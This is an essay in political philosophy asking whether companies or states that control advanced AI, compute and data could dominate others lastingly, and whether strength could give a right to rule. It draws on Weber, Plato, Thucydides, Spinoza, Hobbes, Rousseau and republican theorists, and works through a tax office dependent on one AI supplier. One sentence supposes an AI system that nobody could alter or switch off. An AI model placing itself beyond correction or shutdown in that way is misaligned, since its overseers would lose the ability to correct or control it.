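# Technological superiority and the right of the strongest: can control of advanced AI and data become lasting domination?

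## Power, domination and who controls advanced AI

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026 consists of large computer models that companies train on enormous quantities of text, code, images and other data. These models can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. They take so much equipment and money to build that few companies try, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Political theorists have long asked what being much stronger than others allows someone to do to them, and whether it gives any right to do it. Control of AI, and of the data that companies and governments collect about people, raises these questions again. Can a few companies or states use their lead to dominate others, could such domination last, and could it ever be rightful?

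The answer depends on four steps: having superior capability, turning it into power over others, keeping that power, and being entitled to it. People who write about AI often treat several of these steps as one. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, write that power concentration "occurs as AI capabilities become controlled by fewer actors". This is adequate as a one-line definition, but it leaves out how control of capabilities becomes power over others.

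Suppose a company has a model that finds tumours in medical scans better than any rival model or any radiologist. A country's hospitals buy it, but they keep their radiologists and could switch to a slightly worse product from another firm. The company cannot make the hospitals do anything, because they will leave if it doubles the price. Now suppose the hospitals have let the radiologists go and the other firm has closed. The company can then set whatever price it likes and obtain patients' records by making them a condition of service. It now has power over the hospitals, but it may lose that power in three years if somebody publishes an equally good model that hospitals can run on their own machines. If nobody ever does, and the hospitals comply for fifty years because they have no alternative, the company still has no right to their compliance.

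A right to rule also does not require superior capability. The elected government of a small country can have that right without leading the world in anything. The view that superior strength by itself entitles its holder to rule is called the right of the strongest. The eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau used this phrase for the view, which he rejected.

### Prevailing and being obeyed

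In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) defined power (*Macht*) as the probability that one party to a relationship will get its way even if the other resists, whatever its advantage rests on (Weber, 1922). This definition helps distinguish having a capability from having power. The original wording in *Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft* (1921) is "auch gegen Widerstreben", *even* against resistance, so a party whom nobody dares to oppose also has power.

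Anter points out in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber* that power comes in degrees because it is a probability. Anter also stresses that Weber broke with Thomas Hobbes's older view of power as a kind of possession. For Weber, power exists only in what people do to one another. A hall full of AI chips is a possession, but how much power it brings depends on what the owner can get others to do because of it, so counting the chips is not enough to measure that power.

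Weber's other concept, *Herrschaft*, is also a probability, the likelihood that particular people will obey a particular command. People obey in this strict sense when they act on the command because it is a command, whatever they think of its content. They must be at least minimally willing, though their motive may be anything from dull habit to a calculation of advantage. Anter concludes that rule, unlike power, needs the consent of the ruled. "Consent" seems a strong word for what Weber describes, since he allows that people may submit out of weakness, having no acceptable alternative.

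His own illustration comes from banking. A large bank may be able to force smaller banks into a cartel, and a monopolist may be able to dictate the terms of a sale, but *Herrschaft* begins only when the large bank's managers can give the smaller banks orders, expect them to obey whatever the orders are, and check that they have done so. In the version Anter relates, a bank that already dictates the terms of its loans gets its directors onto a borrower's supervisory board and can then instruct the borrower's executives.

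AI providers, the companies that supply the chips, cloud services or models on which others depend, are mostly in the position of the bank before it has seats on the board. They set prices, change terms and withdraw products, and customers adapt, but the customers' staff don't take orders from them. That would change if a provider's system issued instructions to a ministry's officials in each case and the officials followed them because they came from the system.

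Another of Weber's examples is closer to what people now call a chokepoint, a stage of supply controlled by so few that they can cut others off. A Bedouin chief demands payment from every caravan that passes his stronghold, and he has followers to compel those who refuse. Weber counts this as *Herrschaft*, although the travellers belong to no organisation of the chief's and only need to use the road. A company that controls a stage of AI supply could resemble the bank if it quotes terms, or the chief if it issues demands that others carry out. Weber did not think the line between the two was sharp in practice, and he mentioned the many stages between owing money and debt slavery.

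Weber also thought that self-interest alone is an unstable basis for rule, which is why every system of rule tries to cultivate a belief in its legitimacy. But he treats legitimacy purely as a fact about what people believe and how they behave. In the philosophical sense, legitimate authority is a right to rule that gives people a reason to obey beyond fear or gain, and a ruler could lack that right even if the whole nation sincerely believed in it. Weber's concepts therefore help explain how power arises and lasts, but not whether anyone is entitled to it. He adds that a ruler with a loyal staff and helpless subjects can drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards the subjects, though the ruler's relation to the staff still matters. This point becomes more relevant once machines can do part of the staff's work.

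Talcott Parsons, who edited the English edition, found no satisfactory equivalent for *Herrschaft* and settled on "imperative control", or "authority" where the rule is legitimate. Anter writes "rulership", and many others write "domination". Here, domination instead means being subject to another's power to interfere in one's choices, with no effective control over that power, whether or not the other ever uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) traces this meaning to the modern revival of republican political thought. The hospitals in the example were dominated from the day they lost their alternatives, even if the company never issued a command. Conversely, a citizen who pays a tax imposed by an accountable parliament lives under *Herrschaft* but need not be dominated.

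### What control of advanced AI consists of

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs fit the training data. This takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and running the model for users takes more chips. This processing capacity is called compute. The chips sit in data centres, which need land, cooling and a lot of electricity.

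Chips wear out or fall behind much sooner than buildings do. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the industry's capital spending, Google told investors that about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went to data centres, which last between seven and forty years. These figures suggest that whoever holds a lead in compute has to go on paying to keep it.

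Developers need data to train models, including public text, licensed archives and records of how people use their products. Data about particular people is also a means of influence over them, with or without a frontier model. A trained model is a file of parameters that is very expensive to make but cheap to copy. Most leading developers keep this file on machines they control and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can refuse customers, monitor what they do, change the product or raise the price.

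Skilled staff differ from a company's other assets because they can resign and take much of what they know to a rival. Distribution is also valuable, since a model matters little if nobody uses it. According to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, Microsoft has put AI into Office and Windows, Google into search and YouTube, and Meta into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A company with the second-best model and a billion existing users may have more influence than the maker of the best one.

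The maker of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable machines can run the model, train it further, or remove its built-in restrictions. Because the maker can no longer cut these users off, monitor them or charge them more, such a model would free the hospitals in the example from the developer's control. They would still depend on whoever supplies the chips and data centres, even if they rented computing power from a cloud company. The maker may also keep the next version private, and outsiders who lack the training data and know-how cannot easily build it themselves. Governments can use open-weight models too, including to monitor their own citizens without a foreign company's permission.

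### Who holds it in late 2026

In the United States, the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In China, they include DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which have both released open-weight models, and Alibaba, which also runs a large cloud business.

These companies hold different assets. Google has its own chip designs, data centres, frontier models and billions of users. Meta has models and users but, as International Business Times notes, no public cloud business to rent out computing power. OpenAI relies on data centres that Oracle and others build for it. Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to developers and other customers. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, to its customers in one recent quarter.

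The scale of the spending is a clear sign of how few can take part. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together plan capital expenditure of $720–740 billion for 2026, according to Fitzgerald's count after their third-quarter results. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* that this is nearly three times the level of two years ago. The company figures below are Fitzgerald's, except for Microsoft's quarterly figure, which comes from Chittum (2026), *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

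| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January ($ billion) | Plan for 2026, as of October ($ billion) | Spent July–September 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | 45.2 |

Most, but not all, of this money goes to AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion. The total has stopped rising for now. In July, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put the year's figure at $745 billion. Microsoft has since cut its plan by $5 billion, citing late deliveries of capacity by outside suppliers, and still reports more demand than it can meet. Amazon and Google both say they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars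 is likely.

Outsiders with enough money can still enter the field. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, has budgeted $88.1 billion for 2026 and $278 billion for 2027 to invest in its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

Spending on this scale buys capability but also makes a company dependent on whoever finances it. According to a Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $542.9 billion from their operations, the first time since 2011 that their spending had exceeded that income. The gap has to be financed, and investors have grown nervous. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results. PYMNTS's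 *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* cites a November Bank of America survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. A company that must keep persuading lenders and shareholders cannot use its lead however it likes, though a state that pays out of taxes might be able to.

### Who could dominate whom

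The dominating party could be a company, a state, or a small group inside either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Roman republican writers had separate words for domination by the state (*imperium*) and by private parties (*dominium*). One party can also have power through another. For example, a government that can order a company to suspend a foreign ministry's service, and can count on obedience, has *Herrschaft* over the company and, through it, power over the ministry.

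A small group within an organisation needs to be considered separately because the checks on the organisation may not restrain it. Shareholders, courts and employees can restrain a company, but they can do much less about a chief executive and a few engineers who secretly change what a widely used model does. Similarly, a parliament can do little about a faction in the security services whose plans it does not know.

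In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, on the ground that these systems already screen job applicants and determine loan approvals with little human involvement. They base this view on what the systems do and do not attribute personhood to them. But a loan model has a developer who can alter it and a bank that chose to install it. As long as that remains true, the developer and the bank ultimately hold the power over borrowers. An AI system that nobody could alter or switch off would pose a different danger from domination by its owners.

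Those who control advanced AI could use it to dominate other states or populations, whether their own or someone else's. States can resist with armies, regulators and budgets, and they can band together or retaliate. People without a state on their side can vote where elections are free, and otherwise can strike, protest and refuse to cooperate. How large a lead in AI has to be therefore depends on whom its holder wants to dominate. A government whose models are a year behind the American frontier could not use them to intimidate Washington, but they may be good enough for reading its own citizens' messages.

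## Does superior strength give a right to rule?

The idea that strength gives a right to rule is much older than Rousseau's name for it, "the right of the strongest". Discussions of it tend to cite two of Plato's dialogues, Thucydides's history, and works by Spinoza and Hobbes. These texts differ on whether the strong have a right to rule or simply don't need one, so they don't share a single doctrine.

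### What earlier writers claimed for the strong

In Plato's *Republic* (Paul Shorey's translation, 1930), Thrasymachus, a professional teacher of rhetoric, declares that "the just is nothing else than the advantage of the stronger". When Socrates pretends to think he means physical strength, Thrasymachus explains that he means governments. Whoever rules a city, he says, whether a tyrant, an aristocracy or a democratic majority, makes laws to suit itself, declares it just to obey them, and punishes those who don't. Thrasymachus would find it normal for a company to get its country's AI law drafted to suit itself and then boast of its perfect compliance.

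Socrates objects that rulers sometimes mistakenly order things that harm themselves. If justice means obeying rulers, it then requires subjects to harm the stronger. A listener suggests defining the just as whatever rulers *believe* to be to their advantage. Thrasymachus rejects this and claims instead that a ruler in the strict sense never errs, just as a doctor who misjudges a case is not acting as a doctor at that moment. Socrates replies that a doctor in the strict sense heals the sick, and that earning fees is secondary. By the same reasoning, a ruler in the strict sense looks after the people he rules. Thrasymachus retorts that shepherds fatten their sheep for the benefit of their masters and themselves, and that real rulers see their subjects in the same way.

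Socrates shows that anyone who claims to rule by expertise accepts a standard, the good of the ruled, by which others can judge him. He doesn't show that many rulers meet it. Thrasymachus gives subjects no reason to obey beyond the fear of punishment, so anyone who believed him would obey only while the authorities were watching. He says that obedience benefits the ruler and harms the subject, and he observes that people punish thieves but congratulate a tyrant who enslaves a whole city.

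Callicles, who argues with Socrates in Plato's *Gorgias* (W. R. M. Lamb's translation, 1925), claims that the strong have a right to rule. He thinks the weak majority make the laws and teach people to be ashamed of wanting more than others, because equality benefits the inferior. Nature, he argues, shows among both animals and states that it is right for the better to have more than the worse. He compares education to taming young lions, and imagines a man strong enough to break free and trample on the laws. His historical examples are the Persian invasions of Greece and Scythia. These are odd choices because both invasions failed, and even successful ones would show only that the strong take from the weak, not that they have a right to.

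Plato's Socrates then asks whether the many are stronger than the one, and Callicles agrees at once. It follows that the laws of the many, being those of the stronger, are right by nature. But the many hold that equal shares are just. Callicles protests that he never meant a crowd of slaves who have only physical strength. He meant better people, and when Socrates presses him on who they are, he settles on the wiser. The claim that the wise should rule no longer rests on strength, so it needs a different defence.

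Socrates' reply works only because a crowd can overpower one man. It would fail against someone whose machines could defeat the crowd, if anyone could really rule that way. Callicles would then have to decide whether such a person had a right to rule or only the power to do so.

In 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and more than three thousand soldiers to Melos, a neutral island colonised by Spartans. In Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* (Richard Crawley's translation, 1914), the Athenian envoys refuse to pretend that their past services against Persia, or any wrong the Melians have done, entitle them to the island. They claim no right to rule Melos, because they say right is only in question between equals in power, "while the strong do what they can ...". They add that ruling wherever one can is a law of nature, which they did not make and which the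 Melians would follow too if they had the power.

The Melians answer that everyone in danger benefits from being able to appeal to fairness, and that Athens will need this protection itself if its empire falls. The envoys are content to take that risk. Melos refused to become a tribute-paying ally and eventually surrendered after a siege. The Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children as slaves, and settled the island themselves. Athens lost the war in 404 BC.

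The envoys' statement often accurately describes what the weak can enforce, but it does nothing to justify the Athenians' killing of prisoners who couldn't stop them. The Melians' answer has a weakness too. The envoys had ruled out any talk of justice, so the Melians could appeal only to Athens' self-interest. That appeal gives no reason for restraint to a power that never expects to fall, such as a state that believes its lead in AI is permanent.

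The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza equated right with power. In *A Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), he writes that big fish eat small ones by sovereign natural right. He reasons that God has a right over all things and that the power of nature is the power of God. Since nature's power is the combined power of all individual things, he argues, each thing has a right to do whatever it can. This applies to fools and madmen as much as to the wise. In his unfinished *Political Treatise*, Spinoza concludes that nature forbids only what nobody wants and nobody can do.

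A right of this kind places no duty on anyone else. Even if the big fish may eat the small one, the small one may swim away. Spinoza accepts that a man who promises his goods to a robber may likewise break the promise when he can, and that a sovereign has the right to command only while he can enforce his will. When a government gives many people reasons to unite against it, its right to rule shrinks along with its power.

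Spinoza expects this to make most rulers govern in the public interest, and he quotes the Roman philosopher Seneca as saying that nobody keeps up a tyranny for long. His prediction depends on subjects being able to unite. If a government's surveillance kept its opponents from finding one another, it would remove this check and, by Spinoza's definition, increase the government's right.

Thomas Hobbes defended very strong government, but he did not think strength gave it the right to rule. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that nobody is so much stronger or cleverer than everyone else that he can claim a benefit others can't claim as well. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting or by joining with others. In the chapter *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, Hobbes says that a conqueror's right over the conquered comes from their own covenant, or promise to obey, and not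 from his victory. A captive in chains owes his captor nothing and may justly break out or even kill his captor. His duty begins only when he has promised obedience and the victor trusts him with his bodily freedom.

Hobbes therefore requires consent, but he accepts consent that people give to save their lives, so a conqueror might see little difference between ruling by consent and ruling by force. Advanced AI could undermine his starting assumption that people are roughly equal, if no conspiracy could get through the defences of the person who controlled it. By Hobbes's account, that person would still need people's consent, given by covenant, to have a right to rule them.

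### Rousseau's argument

Rousseau begins his chapter on the right of the strongest, in *The Social Contract* (1762), by pointing out that force is a physical power. People give in to it because they have no choice or, at most, because resisting would be unwise, and neither reason makes giving in a duty. He imagines a brigand surprising him at the edge of a wood with a pistol, which is also a power. He has to hand over his purse, but if he could keep it, his conscience would not require him to give it up.

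He then supposes that force does create right. Anyone who became stronger than the current ruler would then take over the right to rule. A ministry that owed obedience to the maker of the most capable AI model would owe it to a rival company as soon as that company released a better one. People could also legitimately disobey whenever they could get away with it. The only sensible aim would be to become the strongest, so the supposed right would encourage everyone to overthrow whoever held it.

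Finally, Rousseau argues that the word "right" adds nothing to force. While the force lasts, people obey because they must, so a duty to obey would change nothing. When the force fails, the duty ends too. He remarks that if the precept "obey the powers that be" means "yield to force", it is good advice that nobody will ever break.

A duty to obey matters most where enforcement fails, but under the right of the strongest, the duty ends as soon as someone can disobey safely. That is the problem with such a right, rather than its short life, since many genuine rights are temporary. A president's authority ends with the term of office, but during that term, taxpayers who could cheat without anyone finding out still ought to pay.

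Spinoza had already accepted that rulers lose their right when they lose their power, the consequence that Rousseau calls nonsense. Rousseau's argument shows that a right in Spinoza's sense is not the kind of right rulers want when they tell people that they *owe* obedience, though it doesn't show that Spinoza contradicts himself.

Rousseau has established that superior strength by itself creates no duty to obey. The strong may still have a right to rule on some other ground, and the use of force isn't always wrong. An elected government needs police, but its right to collect taxes doesn't come from having them. People can also have strong moral reasons to submit to a power that has no right to rule. Parents who obey an occupying army to protect their children are acting well, but they owe this to their children, not to the army.

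Rousseau ends the chapter by saying that his original question, what makes power legitimate, is still open. His own answer is that legitimate authority must rest on agreement. He also distinguishes subduing a multitude from ruling a society, and says that a man who enslaved half the world would still be a private individual pursuing a private interest. These claims need their own defence, and a reader can reject them while accepting his argument against the right of the strongest.

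The chapter opens with a different, empirical claim. Rousseau writes that the strongest is never strong enough to be master for ever unless he turns strength into right and obedience into duty. If this is false, the strongest might stay master for ever and still have no right to rule. The claim also seems to require only that subjects *believe* in the ruler's right, which is close to Weber's view that self-interest is an unstable basis for rule.

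In 1762 Rousseau argued that even the strongest can't remain master by strength alone. This was easy to believe because every ruler slept, grew old and needed guards. Rousseau compares a dead conqueror's empire to an oak that fire has reduced to ashes. Spinoza also lists sleep, illness and old age among the reasons one person can't stay safe from everyone else, whereas a state can take precautions. AI could reduce these vulnerabilities further if it could replace the guards.

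### Competence, necessity and benefit

People who want today's AI leaders to stay ahead tend to argue that the builders understand the technology best, that a worse rival would otherwise lead, or that the results will be good. They seldom argue that strength gives those leaders a right to rule. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska of Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to armies and governments, call for a closer alliance between the software industry and the state. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes the good that AI could do, but warns against seeing companies as shaping the world on their own. Neither work claims that companies have a right to rule, though someone could use material from either to argue that they do.

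In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter on Catholic teaching) of May 2026, Pope Leo XIV wants to discredit "the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern". This is part of "disarming" AI, by which he means freeing it from monopolies and from the race for military, commercial and geopolitical dominance, not giving it up. His statement contains little argument against the assumption, though Rousseau's argument would serve. The word "automatically" also leaves open whether technical power could confer a right when combined with something else, such as competence, necessity or benefit.

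The argument from competence is that a frontier developer's staff know things about its models that legislators don't. They are likely to see a dangerous new ability first and may be better at telling a serious risk from a false alarm. Someone standing next to a bomb should obey the bomb-disposal expert without waiting for an explanation, and if AI is dangerous enough, perhaps everyone is in that position. Karp and Zamiska's own argument is milder. They complain that many of the best engineers have spent their careers on consumer products, and think engineers owe help to the country that made their success possible.

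But the bomb expert's authority covers only the bomb and ends when the bomb is safe. Someone who knows how to train a model doesn't therefore know how much unemployment a country should accept in return for faster growth. Leo XIV points out that developers "cultivate" AI models more than they build them, and that even the designers have only a limited understanding of how the models work.

Plato's dialogues suggest two more difficulties. Socrates argues that a doctor, in the strict sense, works for the patient, but an AI company also works for its shareholders, whose interests can conflict with the public's. Callicles says that the wiser should rule, but somebody has to decide who is wiser. If the experts decide, they appoint themselves, and if the public decides, the experts' authority comes from the public's choice. The builders' competence is a good reason to consult them, to make them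 disclose what they know, and to hire experts who don't work for them. It is also a reason to believe what they report about their models, but that is different from a reason to obey them.

The argument from necessity is probably the most influential of the three. Karp and Zamiska argue that America's adversaries will build AI weapons whatever American engineers decide, so refusing to build them would leave such weapons to others. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear, if temporary, lead by securing its supply chain, developing AI quickly, and denying or delaying its rivals' access to chips. The coalition would use AI for military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. The strongest point in favour of this view is that holding back also has consequences. If a government that jails its critics gained an unbeatable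 lead, people far beyond its borders could lose their freedom, and those who could have prevented this would share the blame.

If all of this is true, it might justify building the technology and using it in defence. But it would not give the democracies a right to rule, just as a neighbour who breaks down a door to put out a fire does not come to own the house. Countries in neither camp might have good reason to hope that the democracies win, but they would not owe the democracies obedience.

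Every competitor can also make this argument. Officials in Beijing can make it about Washington, and each American developer can make it about the others. If it gave them all a right to rule, each would have a right to rule the others. Finally, the lead could outlast the danger that justified it. Amodei hopes that democracies might turn their lead into a durable advantage, which he calls an "eternal 1991". Democratic institutions might restrain the winning governments at home, but people in other countries cannot vote in their elections.

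In the encyclical's fifth chapter, Leo XIV describes an apparently limitless race to develop and control ever more powerful technologies, in which some powers try to keep their supremacy and others try to seize it. He argues against the idea that there is no alternative to this race. He thinks that "might makes right" is replacing the force of international law, and that states increasingly weaken or bypass international courts. He blames the false realism of treating war as an unavoidable part of human nature. He answers those who call it irresponsible not to prepare for conflict by saying that Realpolitik is the irresponsible course, because it leads people to resign themselves to war.

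This answer is too quick, because a government can prepare for a war it does not think inevitable, and if it disarms alone, its citizens bear the risk. But Leo XIV does allow self-defence "in the strictest sense", and he makes a better case when he describes a healthy realism. It would start from states' actual interests, fears and constraints, and look for credible institutions and "verifiable guarantees". If rivals could check that each was holding back, the fear that a worse one would take the lead would be a much weaker reason to race. The encyclical does not explain how states could check this for AI.

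Amodei's essay, which is mostly about the benefits of AI, says it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He hopes it will also bring rapid growth to poor countries. Someone might argue that people who achieve this deserve to rule, and that complaints about who chose them would look petty beside the lives they had saved. Results do matter to legitimacy, since a government that lets its people starve loses much of its claim to their obedience. Karp and Zamiska write that the public will forgive a decadent ruling class only if it delivers economic growth and security. They may well be right, but this is about what people tolerate, which is legitimacy in Weber's sense.

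Rousseau considers a similar defence of despotism, that the despot gives his subjects peace. He first asks whether this peace outweighs the harm done by the despot's wars, his greed and his ministers' misconduct. He adds that people can also live peacefully in dungeons, and that the Greeks in the Cyclops's cave lived peacefully while they waited to be eaten. These comparisons would be unfair to a company that cured cancer, but his first question would still apply, because the company might also harm the people it had helped.

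Even a large net benefit would not be enough to give its provider a right to rule. The inventor of a vaccine deserves payment and gratitude, but nobody thinks she may set taxes. Anyone claiming a right to rule on the basis of a benefit would at least have to show that people could not have the benefit without being ruled. This seems unlikely for medicine, since hospitals can buy a drug without obeying its maker. It is more plausible for safety, if only a single controller could prevent some catastrophic misuse of AI, but that is the argument from necessity again, with the same problems.

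Amodei's proposal to share AI's benefits in return for support also resembles one way Spinoza thinks a person can hold another in his power, which is to bind him so closely with a benefit that he prefers to live by his benefactor's wishes. The other ways are to tie him up, disarm him or frighten him. Spinoza thinks fear and benefits can control someone's mind as well as his body, but only while the fear or hope lasts. A country that joined a coalition to get medicines would have a good reason to cooperate, but that reason might end when the deliveries stopped.

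Spinoza also distinguishes a slave, who obeys in his master's interest, from a son, who obeys in his own, and a subject, who obeys in the common interest that includes his own. Rulers who used AI entirely for other people's good might still be treating them as children, though not as slaves. Spinoza thinks democracy is the most natural form of government because nobody in it gives up his right so completely that he has no further say. If the ruled can judge the results and dismiss the ruler, the ruler's authority depends on their judgment. Otherwise, rulers who claim to govern well are judging their own performance.

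Rousseau argues that even if people could give away their own liberty, they could not give away their children's. An arbitrary government would be legitimate only if every generation were free to accept or reject it, and the government would then no longer be arbitrary. If everyone alive in 2030 gladly handed control of AI to a benefactor whom nobody could later remove, their grandchildren would not have consented to that rule.

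### Who decides an AI system's values

Leo XIV makes another objection, which would apply even if AI companies never claimed to govern anyone. AI developers call their effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values "alignment". He does not think alignment is enough unless the public can debate the ethical principles developers use and judge them by common standards of justice. He warns that the people who control AI will otherwise build their own morality into it, as a kind of "invisible infrastructure".

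Developers' influence over a model's answers would be a problem even if their moral vision were good. If millions of people ask the same model about assisted dying, a strike or a disputed election, its developer has influenced which considerations they hear first and which requests the model refuses. The developer has given nobody an order, so this is not domination (*Herrschaft*) in Weber's sense, and users may not realise that anybody made a choice.

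But somebody has to make these choices. Leo XIV holds that every technical tool embodies choices and priorities, and he approves of building sound values into AI systems as far as possible. A careful company might choose these values better than a parliament, particularly where a majority is hostile to a minority. So he objects to developers choosing values only when nobody else can effectively challenge them. He wants communities to take part in these decisions instead of merely overseeing standards that others have set, and he wants it to be clear who must justify a decision and put right any harm.

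He does not say who should decide when communities disagree, as Catholic and secular users of the same model might about assisted dying. If developers publish the principles they train their models to follow, outsiders can argue about them, but the developers still decide whether to change them. Users would have more control if they could switch to a model with different values.

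## When dependence on a provider amounts to domination

Users have some control over the company that makes their AI model if they can easily switch to another, but otherwise they have to hope that it behaves well. Republican political philosophers consider this dependence a loss of freedom even if the company does behave well. They take their name from the Roman republic, whose writers contrasted the free person with the slave. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived the idea in the late twentieth century, arguing against Isaiah Berlin, who had defined "negative" freedom as the absence of obstruction by other people.

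Skinner and Pettit's usual example is a slave whose master never interferes with him, out of kindness or laziness. They say the slave is unfree because he can do as he likes only while his master lets him. By Berlin's negative definition he is free, since nobody obstructs him. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) gives a modern version, in which an employer could fire staff for what they say about the government but lets them speak freely at election time. The staff depend on this indulgence, which they could lose if the employer sold the business or changed their mind.

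*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) uses a test that Pettit published in 1996. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in certain of the other's choices. For Pettit, interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving someone about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. He considers domination a serious complaint only when it affects choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as speaking, moving house or making contracts. He calls these basic liberties. In his view, people need enough protection to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, but not protection against every trivial interference.

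A promise to behave well does not provide this kind of protection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Lovett, another leading republican, argued in 2010 that powerful people cannot even reduce domination by regulating themselves. Hoeksema (2025), in *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, illustrates the problem with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022. That December, Twitter suspended several journalists, then restored their accounts after most voters in a poll favored doing so. Musk next asked users whether he should step down as head of the company. More than 17 million votes were cast, 57.5% of them in favor, and he gave up the chief executive's job the following May. The users got their way both times, but only because Musk let them, and he still owned the company. Likewise, an AI provider's published commitment never to cut off a hospital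 protects the hospital only as long as the company intends to honor it, unless somebody else can enforce it.

### A tax office with one supplier

Lovett's 2010 theory sets three conditions for domination. The weaker party must be dependent, meaning that it would lose a lot by leaving the relationship. The stronger party must have more power over the weaker than the weaker has over it. And this power must be arbitrary, meaning that no effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned reliably constrain it.

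Suppose a country's tax office uses one company's model to check returns, answer letters and choose whom to audit. The model runs in the company's data centres. Switching to another model would take 18 months, because the office would have to test it on past returns, rewrite the surrounding software and retrain its staff. The contract lets the company end the service for any reason on one month's notice. If the company broke the contract, a court would take about three years to award damages.

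The office depends on the company because it could be without a working system for 17 months if the company stopped the service. Their power is unequal, because the company would lose one customer's fees while the country would lose much of its revenue. The company's power is arbitrary, because it alone decides whether to stop. So the company dominates the office, however good its service has been. The officials may already be adjusting to this. They might drop an inquiry into the company's own taxes without being threatened, just as a slave flatters a master who has never hit him.

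The result changes with the time the office needs to switch, the notice it gets and what a court can do.

| Time to switch | Notice the company must give | What a court can do | Does the company dominate the office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1 month | Award damages after three years | Yes. The office could be without a system for 17 months. |
| 3 weeks | 1 month | Award damages after three years | Hardly. At worst the office loses three weeks. |
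| 18 months | 24 months | Award damages after three years | Yes. The company can ignore the notice period and pay later. |
| 18 months | 24 months | Order the service to continue, within a day | Hardly. The office has time to leave, and the company must wait. |
| 18 months | 1 month | Order the service to continue, within a day, unless the office has broken the contract | Hardly, as long as the office keeps to the contract. |

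A notice period therefore protects the office only if a court can enforce it before the service stops. If the data centres and the company's assets are all abroad, a domestic court may be unable to enforce its order.

The company could also interfere without ending the service. It could triple the price, or alter the model to flag fewer returns from the company's business partners. Two years' notice of withdrawal would not protect the office from a change it never detects. The office would be free of this power too only if it could test each new version and keep using the old one if it didn't like the results.

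Republicans disagree about whether enforceable rules are enough when the stronger party has written them. Suppose the company publishes a tariff that allows it to raise prices by 40% every January, and courts hold it to that figure. Lovett's early work implies that this reduces domination, because the power is no longer arbitrary. He allowed that apartheid might have stopped being domination, though not oppression, if officials had strictly followed explicit rules. Pettit holds that power is dominating unless the people subject to it share in controlling it. His view is more convincing here, since the company could write itself a rule that permits almost anything. Predictable terms would still let the office budget for the increases and plan its departure.

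Theorists also disagree about whether domination requires unequal power. Suppose the tax office's fees made up a third of the company's revenue, so that each could ruin the other. Under Lovett's 2010 theory, neither would dominate the other. Andreas Schmidt objected in 2018 that two equally skilled gunslingers dominate each other, because either can kill the other by drawing first, and Lovett has since dropped the condition of unequal power. Callum Zavos MacRae replied in 2024 that the gunslingers depend on each other's will, but that domination is a complaint about unequal status. Whether or not this counts as domination, a provider and a government that can ruin each other are not secure, and taxpayers could suffer from a fight between them.

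### What AI adds

Taxpayers depend on the tax office and, through it, on the company. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that AI systems in health care, finance, the courts and public administration hold arbitrary power over citizens' basic liberties. Earlier writers on digital domination concentrated on online platforms such as Facebook and Uber. Maas adds sectors that people need to exercise their basic liberties. For example, someone who doesn't get the treatment they need may be unable to find a job. People also can't switch tax authorities the way they can close a Facebook account.

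Maas rejects the hope that AI systems will become accountable once they can explain their decisions. A dictator, Maas argues, could explain exactly when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects, and they would still have no means of making him serve their interests. Maas therefore wants laws that would let citizens force developers, and the institutions that use their systems, to take account of what citizens say.

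In this short paper, Maas moves quickly from dependence on a system to domination by those behind it. If an audited taxpayer can appeal to an independent tribunal that examines her return afresh and can overrule the tax office, neither the office nor the company has arbitrary power over what she finally pays. Use of the same model might therefore subject taxpayers to domination in one country but not in another. Maas could accept this, since the paper attributes digital domination more to gaps in the law than to the technology itself.

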